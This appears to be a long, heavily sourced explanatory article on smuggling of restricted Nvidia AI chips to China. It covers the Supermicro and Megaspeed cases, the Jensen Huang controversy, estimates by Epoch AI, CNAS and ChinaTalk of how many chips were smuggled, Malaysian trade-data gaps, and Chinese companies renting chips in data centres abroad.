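Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The first carries up to 20 years in prison, and the next two up to five years each. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

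Sun's guilty plea adds evidence of a smuggling conspiracy beyond the allegations, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did, which a jury will have to decide. Liaw, who is 71 and has left Supermicro's board, denies the charges. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that his trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027, and that his lawyer had disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro that might matter to the defence. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the company that receives one may be only a witness. Chang has never appeared in court.

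Prosecutors treat Supermicro's compliance team as a victim of the deception. The company said in March that the defendants had acted against its policies and that it was cooperating fully. In August it added that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement does not cover everyone who held a senior post during the alleged scheme, when Liaw was one of the company's top executives. Whether anyone else in management suspected something is still unknown.

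### Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company, started in Singapore in 2023. It rented out computing power, so it had an obvious reason to buy Nvidia chips in bulk. It could generally rent them to Chinese customers as long as the chips stayed outside China. Determining whether the business was lawful therefore required knowing where the chips were.

According to press counts, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which about 86,000 were catalogued at its sites. The remaining 50,000 or more are about 28 times the number that Hsu's scheme apparently delivered to China. This gap doesn't prove diversion, because some processors may have been in storage or in transit when the catalogue was made, others may have been at sites it missed, and Megaspeed may have resold some lawfully outside China. In eight-chip servers, 50,000 running chips would draw around 60 megawatts, not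 counting cooling. Anyone operating them outside China would therefore have a very large electricity contract, which would help to prove that they are there.

Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and said it had found no sign of diversion. Commerce Department investigators had begun their own inquiry into the company in 2024. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The case later moved to the Justice Department, which had asked for it. A supplier may have good reasons to talk to investigators about a customer, but critics in Congress want to know whether the contact influenced the inquiry. The Commerce Department says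 it acted "strictly by the book".

### The December indictment

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors brought a superseding indictment, a new set of charges that replaces the old one. It adds Shao to the case and charges him, Liaw and Chang with the same three conspiracies as in March. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) details the allegations, drawing on the Justice Department's announcement and Associated Press reporting.

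Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, owns several companies, one of which develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors allege that he paid for Nvidia servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his companies to hide the real buyers. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes the US attorney, Jamie McDonald, as saying that some of Megaspeed's customers had "ties to the Chinese military". One of these was allegedly a conglomerate. "Ties" can mean anything from ownership to a supply contract, so the quote does not establish that the armed forces used the servers.

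The indictment also says that Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Prosecutors say Sun told Liaw that Supermicro did not sell to Megaspeed, which would have failed its compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers for Shao, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If each server held eight chips, the order was for more than 8,000 chips.

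Other messages in the indictment bear on what Liaw knew. Around 1 April 2025 he thanked Shao for "bringing big business". Later that month Shao sent him a group photograph that included Megaspeed's former chief executive. In July, after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, Liaw allegedly told Shao that Supermicro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked him to order 256 quickly. Liaw also sent Shao a screenshot of an October 2025 New York Times article about Megaspeed and whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji.

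If the messages are authentic and complete, they will make it hard for Liaw to argue that he had never heard who the buyer was. They are weaker evidence of where the servers went. To prove that, prosecutors will need shipping records or witnesses such as Sun. They may never get to question Shao, who is probably in China.

Servers bought through a Japanese company might not appear in Megaspeed's import figures. The machines in the indictment may therefore be largely separate from the roughly 50,000 unexplained processors, and neither figure confirms the other.

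Megaspeed has called itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and says it is conducting an internal inquiry. In November it said it takes US export law "extremely seriously". [citation needed]

### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

Megaspeed became a political matter in November 2026 because of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who led the company until 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, acknowledged an affair with her. On 5 November the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked him for a closed-door briefing. Their announcement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026), called Alice Huang "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset".

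That description comes from press reports, not an official finding. US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence, but Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The December indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing, but it refers several times to an "Owner-1", who the Associated Press thought matched her description.

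Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November and also left its board. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily and that Harvey Jones became Nvidia's first board chairman. The following week the board said it did not intend to bring Huang back. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that the board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, after President Trump had publicly called for his return. Huang is again president and chief executive, and Kress is again chief financial officer. During the eleven days Huang was away, Kress announced that licensed H200 shipments to China had stopped.

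According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026), Vice President JD Vance worked before the vote to secure assurances for the board that the administration did not consider Huang a national security threat and that he did not face criminal charges. Blanche repeated on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. The government was still investigating Megaspeed, so these assurances reflect the evidence it had at the time.

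No one has proven that the relationship affected Nvidia's sales. Huang reportedly told the board that there was nothing improper about it. Details of the affair were still unclear when he resigned, so it is hard to compare its timeline with Megaspeed's orders. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 suggests that Megaspeed did not have permanent protection, but it may have had better access to scarce chips, or an easier review, before then.

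Several inquiries might answer these questions. A committee of Nvidia's independent directors is investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang through the affair. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, is looking at whether Nvidia misled investors. The House chairmen also asked Kessler and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to appear, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). A fourth House chairman, Brett Guthrie, requested briefings from Nvidia and the Commerce Department, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*.

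About a week after his return, Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors for 11 hours. He admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known, as Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. He also said Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. A Republican senator has since demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which could help check Huang's account by showing what the government told the company and when.

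Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the testimony showed "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). The phrase also has a legal meaning, since deliberate ignorance is no defence under the EAR. Mast's remark is an accusation, and no court has ruled on it. Combs (2026) reported in *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims* that Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement.

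### What the sellers' checks caught and missed

Supermicro put its hold on Megaspeed at the end of February 2025 and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June, both months before the New York Times article. But a hold applies only to a named customer. According to prosecutors, the same demand came back under the name of a Japanese company, which Supermicro had no immediate reason to refuse. Supermicro could still have asked the new buyer where it would run a thousand servers, as Lenovo could have asked Hsu, and who was paying for them. If Shao financed the purchases, as prosecutors allege, tracing the payments might have revealed his involvement, which the order form did not show.

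Nvidia's ban came at least three months after Supermicro's hold. A customer that fails one seller's checks can use such a delay to try to buy from another, unless the first seller warns the rest of the supply chain.

The Company-1 case shows that verifying the end user is much harder when the seller's own staff help with the deception. The compliance team asked for proof of the end user and allegedly received forgeries that two colleagues, one of them a board member, had helped prepare. Salespeople usually know a customer best, but they also gain from the sale. A compliance team can protect itself by getting some of its evidence from people who don't, such as the data centre's landlord or the utility that supplies it.

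Supermicro went beyond paperwork and sent auditors to Company-1's warehouse in August 2025, but this was about three months after the servers in the $510 million allegation had left for China. Even if the auditors had recognised the replicas immediately, they could only have stopped further sales.

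## How many chips have been smuggled

Court papers and customs records show only the smuggling that someone has noticed. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade data held perhaps 450 chips, at about $30,000 each, while the Supermicro case alone may involve tens of thousands. A total therefore requires an estimate of how much went undetected. Three groups have published such estimates, with central figures in the hundreds of thousands of chips by the end of 2025 and very wide margins of error.

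The most detailed estimate is an April 2026 study by Epoch AI, which calculates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One calculation starts with chips diverted from lawful supply chains, and the other with chips resold inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree. The study counts only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

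Both calculations are Monte Carlo simulations. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, within limits the researchers consider plausible, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range contains 90% of the results. Unlike a survey's margin of error, this range reflects the researchers' judgement about the inputs.

### Adding up the alleged cases

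For diversion, Epoch AI listed the 2024 and 2025 cases in which indictments or press reports gave a quantity, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Supermicro's sales to Company-1, at about 141,000 H100e, and the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites, at about 111,000 H100e, make up almost 90% of that computing power. No court has established the quantity in either case. The 1,776 chips in Hsu's plea agreement account for less than 1% of the computing power.

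The conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) adds some guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that half of the Supermicro chips and 80% of the Megaspeed chips were B200s. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors were all H100s, they would count for less than half as much as they do under that assumption.

The model then discounts the list, because allegations can be false and diverted chips can fail to arrive. The general discount assumes reports are 80% accurate, with a 90% range of 61% to 94%. The two largest cases also have their own ranges. For Supermicro, the range is $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers reaching China. The lower figure reflects the indictment's claim that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went there. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is weaker, the range runs from none of the missing chips to all 50,000.

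### Allowing for undetected smuggling

The next step is to scale the total up for cases nobody has discovered. In simplified form:

estimated total = alleged total × reporting accuracy ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all diverted computing power that has come to light. Multiplying 282,000 H100e by 80% accuracy gives about 226,000, which is then divided by the detection rate to estimate the total. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the detection rate.

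| Detection rate | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million |
| 25% | 902,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 |

Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25%, but its full model gives a median of only about 530,000 H100e diverted, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the difference arises because the model separately discounts the two largest cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Taking the middle of each range cuts Supermicro to about 106,000 H100e and Megaspeed to about 56,000, which reduces the list's total to roughly 191,000. The same formula then gives 612,000 at a 25% detection rate. The rest of the difference depends on the shapes of the probability distributions, since the median of a combined calculation does not generally equal the result of combining the medians.

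The study gives its detection range as 10% to 80% (median 25%) in the main text, but as 10% to 60% (median 24.5%) in a note. The difference hardly affects the central estimate, but it matters at the low end. In the simplified formula, a detection rate of 60% gives a total of 376,000, a third more than a rate of 80% does.

Nobody can work out the detection rate from detected cases alone, so Epoch AI used the rates for other offences as a guide, mainly tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a regular chip smuggler can often reconstruct earlier deals from records.

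The detection rate may be even higher. A scheme the size of Supermicro's involves billions of dollars and enough servers to need a very large power supply, so it is harder to hide than a few boxes of chips. If big schemes are usually discovered, multiplying them by four overstates the total. But investigations take years. The December 2026 indictment described a 2025 order for more than 1,000 servers that was not on Epoch AI's list, and other cases from the same period may still be secret.

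### Counting sales inside China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of brokers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, so it doesn't require a list of cases. For 2024 the model uses a range of 38 to 150 brokers, centred on about 75, which is close to the roughly 70 that the Wall Street Journal counted. For 2025, when reporters published fewer counts, it widens the range to between 20 and 200.

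The volume per broker is far less certain, at 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2024, multiplying the low estimates for brokers and volume gives fewer than 8,000 chips, while multiplying the high estimates gives 1.8 million. The geometric mean of the volume range is about 1,560 chips per broker, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips for 75 brokers in 2024.

Epoch AI adjusted its estimate to allow for much larger sellers, such as Gate of the Era, between April and July 2025, when the H20 was banned. It also allowed for all brokers' sales to rise and fall together from year to year, because they depend on the same supply and demand. It assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through brokers whom reporters could find, and raised the total to include chips that buyers import for themselves. Its median estimate was about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

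A few very large sellers can account for most of a total like this, and reporters are more likely to hear about them than about the typical broker. Brokers may also sell to one another, so the method could count the same chip more than once.

### The combined estimate

Epoch AI combined the estimates from the two sides, giving diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is about 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median number of actual chips is about 466,000.

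The combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though diversion had more weight. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging random draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, because a low result requires a low draw from both. The combined range therefore starts at 290,000, higher than the low end of either estimate's own range.

The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the errors on the two sides are independent. Five cases appear in both sets, including those of the brokers known as William and Mike, and much of the rest relies on the same few newspaper investigations. If those investigations were misleading, both sides could be wrong in the same direction, and the true uncertainty would be greater than the combined range suggests.

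### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Epoch AI took much of its resale method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. In October 2023, they had forecast a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted smuggling effort.

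Their model has two routes. In the first, small shell companies buy from resellers and supply 38 to 150 sellers in China, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, between one and ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips each and send on 40% to 99% of them. The researchers gave a 75% chance that only the first route was in use in 2024, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the framework was wrong.

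The volume per seller is the weakest part of this estimate too. Grunewald and Fist calculated from press reports that an average seller moved about 200 chips a year, the bottom of their range. With 75 sellers, that would be 15,000 chips a year. Their range extends higher because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000 chips or more. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers warned that some listings were probably fake.

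If the later allegations are right, the second route deserved more weight, since two data-centre companies now dominate the list of alleged cases. But much of that trade took place in 2025, after the period the CNAS model covers.

After the first Supermicro arrests in March 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that 452,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The total adds the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024, counting each chip as one H100 equivalent, to ChinaTalk's own estimate of 312,000 for 2025. Its 2025 estimate had been 240,000 before the arrests, so this one case raised it by 30%.

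The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. The figures come from the comparison in Epoch AI's study, where the CNAS median is slightly lower than the rounded 140,000 in the CNAS paper.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
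| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in numbers of chips. CNAS assumed that about a third of the 2024 chips were A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's processing power, while Epoch AI assumed that about a sixth were. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that Blackwell chips made up roughly half the total, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. It cites the Financial Times investigation and the Supermicro indictment, which both describe B200s going to China.

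Each group's median falls within the other two groups' ranges, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS result for 2024 unchanged. Epoch AI's range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year is the CNAS range of 17 to 1,000 a month multiplied by twelve. The Supermicro case also raised both estimates for 2025.

ChinaTalk's cumulative range of 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e needs particular caution because its low end is the sum of the two years' low figures and its high end is the sum of their high figures. It would be a true 90% range only if the errors in both years were always equally extreme and in the same direction.

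### Whether Epoch AI counted some chips twice

Epoch AI treated Company-1 and Megaspeed as different companies, and noted reports that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia directly and from Aivres, another server builder. The December indictment now alleges that Supermicro's co-founder also arranged servers for Megaspeed, so the same machines may appear under both names.

Double counting would require some of Company-1's servers to have been included in Megaspeed's import figures before they disappeared, and no public evidence shows that. The order allegedly meant to go through a Japanese company is not evidence of double counting, because those servers should not appear in Company-1's purchases or, probably, in Megaspeed's imports. If they reached China, Epoch AI probably missed them. Press reports identify the buyer of the $2.5 billion worth of servers as OBON, a Bangkok firm, according to Grunewald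 (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*.

Complete overlap would lower the estimate but not overturn it. Removing Megaspeed from the simplified calculation, using the middle values for the two large cases, reduces the result from 612,000 to about 435,000 H100e. The resale side would not change because it does not use the list.

Nvidia later said that visits to more Megaspeed warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the missing chips, Grunewald reports, but it did not say how many it found there. If Nvidia is right and the chips stayed where they were, Megaspeed's entry should be close to zero.

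A newer allegation, however, suggests the total could be higher. Two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 restricted chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. It is unclear how many of these were Megaspeed's. If the claim is true and none of the chips were already on Epoch AI's list, the known cases would total almost 400,000 chips, close to the study's median for all smuggling, detected or not. The detection rate would then have to be far above 25%, or the total far above 466,000. But the claim comes from two unnamed people, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

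### The gap in Malaysia's trade data

Customs statistics offer a check that does not depend on brokers or indictments, because the exporting and importing countries normally both record a trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the two sets of records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

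Smuggling would explain why the gap runs in this direction. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide restricted servers, but the importer in China can declare them openly because the trade is legal there. Malaysian officials have caught exporters using false descriptions. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers described in the paperwork as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Later in the year the authorities intercepted a $12.2 million shipment with papers describing it as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If these servers had got through, Malaysia's statistics would not have recorded them as servers. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia, but the authorities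 did not name the destinations.

Gaps like this also have innocent causes. Import statistics usually record where goods were made, while export statistics usually record where the exporter says they are going. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can therefore appear as an import from Malaysia in China's records and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. Malaysia builds servers on a large scale. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has a plant in the southern state of Johor, and Supermicro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). Many of those servers contain no restricted chips, and until April 2025 some could legally have been shipped to China with H20s inside.

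Countries may also treat goods in transit or in free-trade zones differently, or classify a partly assembled server as parts. Import figures, unlike export figures, usually include freight and insurance, but that normally adds only a few per cent and cannot explain a sixfold difference.

Malaysia's own imports are just as ambiguous. The country imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Some may have gone on to China, but companies were also building data centres in Malaysia, and buyers were hurrying to beat a planned US rule on chip exports, as Tom's Hardware noted at the time.

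If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled servers, it would represent about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e, at the prices and chip mix Epoch AI assumed for Supermicro. That is well within the study's total, since Malaysia is only one route. It cannot be added to the total, because the servers may be the same ones in the Supermicro or Megaspeed cases.

### The smuggled share of China's computing power

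Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, and about 3% of the world's, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Their share of China's total would be about a fifth at the low end of the estimate and more than half at the high end. Epoch AI estimates that the chips China had bought legally or made itself came to around 1.2 million H100e.

ChinaTalk's figures allow a comparison, because it estimated each source separately:

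| Source of computing power | H100e (median) |
|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

Smuggled chips make up about 16% of this total and a quarter of the computing power inside China. The second figure is the fairer comparison with Epoch AI's estimate of a third. The two groups broadly agree on the lawful supply, so most of the remaining difference comes from their estimates of smuggling. Both count chips that arrived, and ChinaTalk says it did not subtract those that have since burned out.

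The CNAS shares look much smaller because they cover only the computing power China acquired in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up 10% of the new capacity for training models (90% range: 1% to 40%) and 6% of the new capacity for running them. The second share is lower because China was also buying large numbers of H20s, which are good at running models. H100e does not reflect that strength, so Epoch AI's share probably overstates how much smuggled chips contribute to running models.

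### What is known about 2026

None of the three models covers 2026. The closest substitute is Grunewald's November estimate that smuggled and rented chips together made up almost half of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI was unsure whether smuggling would rise or fall. Washington had relaxed its rules for the H200, which could reduce demand for smuggled chips, and investigators had broken up several large operations. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November, fewer than smugglers moved in an average quarter of 2025 if Epoch AI's median estimate is right. Chip prices on the mainland also rose sharply, which could mean that fewer chips were getting through or that more buyers wanted them.

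The seizures in Malaysia and the Taiwanese case over B300 servers show that people were still trying to smuggle chips, but they are weak evidence of how often others succeeded. The trend is also harder to judge from the number of servers because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so smugglers could move fewer chips than in 2024 and still deliver more computing power.

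## Renting restricted chips in data centres outside China

Chinese companies that cannot import restricted chips can rent them in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan and use them over a network. US rules generally allowed this until November 2026. Published estimates are rough, but most suggest that Chinese companies get more computing power by renting chips abroad than by smuggling them into China.

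### From the contract to the trained model

Chinese companies typically lease data centres that non-Chinese firms own and operate, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation. For a large order, a Chinese company often agrees to rent several thousand chips for some years before a cloud company elsewhere in Asia buys the servers, knowing that the rent will cover the cost. The server builder then ships them to the cloud company's data centre. Before November 2026, this shipment usually needed no licence.

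Once the machines are running, the customer's engineers log in from China or from an office near the data centre, install their software and work much as they would in their own building. Before they can train a model, they have to get their data there. Fifteen trillion words and word fragments, a common amount for a large language model, take up about 60 terabytes, which takes five or six days to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. Video takes up far more space, and physically carrying it can be quicker than sending it over the internet. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives.

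Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills two terabytes. The same connection can send that to China in under five hours. The company can then run the model in China on Chinese chips, or leave a copy abroad to serve foreign customers. The Financial Times found Chinese companies doing both.

The delay over long distances is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies could use chips abroad for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cited it. The chips have to exchange results very quickly, but they are all in the same building, and it hardly matters if an engineer's command takes a tenth of a second to arrive. Chinese law is a greater obstacle. Technology companies may not move private data out of the country, so a model customised with a Chinese client's own data has to be trained in China.

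### Hourly rental, dedicated clusters and foreign subsidiaries

The simplest option is to open an account with a large American cloud provider and pay by the hour. The customer can stop at any time, but may struggle to get thousands of the newest chips in one place for months. The chips can also be in the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, says that such rentals were also legal. Tan found much less information about them and suspects that Chinese companies prefer third countries because US agencies can gather intelligence more easily on US soil.

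For a long training run, a company is more likely to lease a whole cluster that the owner builds for it. The company can choose the chips and the network between them, and does not share the machines with other customers, but it has to commit for years. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. American cloud companies also build such clusters. The largest single project ChinaTalk reports is one Oracle is building for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

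A Chinese company can sign either kind of contract through a foreign subsidiary, which can also employ engineers and pay bills locally. A subsidiary in Singapore may look like an ordinary local customer, but it could not simply buy the chips, because its parent is Chinese. It could own the building and the cooling equipment, as long as a company without a Chinese parent owned the servers.

### Why renting was generally lawful

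The EAR control goods, software and technology. In January 2009 BIS published an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a foreign customer's remote use of software on an American server was not an export, provided the customer could not download the software and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

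The EAR applied to the export of a server to Malaysia, but generally not to the service of letting a company in Shanghai run calculations on it. Even an organisation on the Entity List could in principle rent computing power, since the list restricts supplies of controlled items. Tan cites at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

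There were exceptions for some military and weapons uses. In May 2025 BIS warned that a company might need a licence to export advanced chips to a cloud provider if it knew the provider would use them to train AI models for a Chinese company, and that the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles). Americans could also break the law by knowingly supporting such work, even if they exported nothing. Military intelligence covers only the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, not every company or university that does military research.

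These exceptions also depended on what the seller or provider knew. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so. A provider that did not monitor its customers would seldom learn that one was training a model for military intelligence.

The servers also had to have reached the data centre legally. The EAR forbid anyone to use or service an item knowing that its export broke the rules, so a cloud company could not make diverted chips lawful by renting them out. In July 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, a senior White House official accused it of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. If the chips had been in Thailand lawfully, renting them would not normally have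 been an offence. The accusation was not a criminal charge, and the official had not coordinated it with the Commerce Department, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A few days later BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely, alongside those from which smugglers send chips. Stanciuc points out that this was odd, since remote use was still legal. Earlier attempts to restrict remote use had failed. The Biden administration included some limits on cloud access in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A bill to give BIS explicit authority over remote access passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version.

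### The documented leases

Journalists reported the best-known arrangements, relying mostly on unnamed people familiar with the deals. None of the arrangements in the table has led to public criminal charges.

| Chinese customer | Owner and location of the chips | Chips | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | November 2025 |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Unnamed companies, Southeast Asia | Unknown | November 2025 |
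| Tencent | Datasection, Osaka and Sydney | Much of a stock of 15,000 B200s and B300s | Late 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s planned | March 2026 |

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced its chips from Nvidia to Aivres, a server builder in Silicon Valley, and then to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, which paid about $100 million for 32 racks. The machines are in Jakarta, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports, although PC Gamer's headline on the investigation described chips making their way to China. Fudzilla dates the sale to mid-2024. Indosat probably placed the order then, because Nvidia did not ship racks of this type in volume until around the end of the year.

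Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer. The Chinese company Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The US government put Inspur on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, but Aivres could still buy from Nvidia because it is an American company. INF Tech was not on the list.

Tan argues that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The second claim is true only of the very largest models. Together, the chips have roughly the computing power of 5,300 H100s and could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half. Smaller models need far less computing power, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

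Tencent's lease is the best documented, because the chips' owner, Tokyo-based Datasection, is a listed company. Datasection has described its customer as one of the world's largest cloud providers. According to Wccftech, the Financial Times identified the customer as Tencent and put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion. Tan describes all 15,000 chips as B200s, but DIGITIMES reports that the Sydney cluster has 10,000 of the newer B300s and that Datasection ordered 5,000 B200s separately.

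NauNau Japan is the intermediary between Datasection and Tencent. It accounted for 30.5 billion yen of Datasection's revenue in the year to March 2026, essentially all of the company's AI infrastructure revenue, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. An outsider reading the accounts would see a Japanese customer. When a reporter asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

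ByteDance's plan in Malaysia is larger. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems, again from Aivres, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani said its existing hardware was worth about $100 million, according to The Standard's *Chinas ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips WSJ reports*. Aolani would have to expand its hardware about 25-fold for this one customer. The report describes a plan and does not show that the systems' 36,000 chips are in use. The Decoder reported that ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia.

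Aolani would formally own and run the cluster, and it told Reuters that it fully followed the export rules. Nvidia defended both this arrangement and Datasection's. According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, Nvidia said that the rules let approved firms build and run clouds outside controlled countries "by design", and that winning their business helped keep American technology in the lead.

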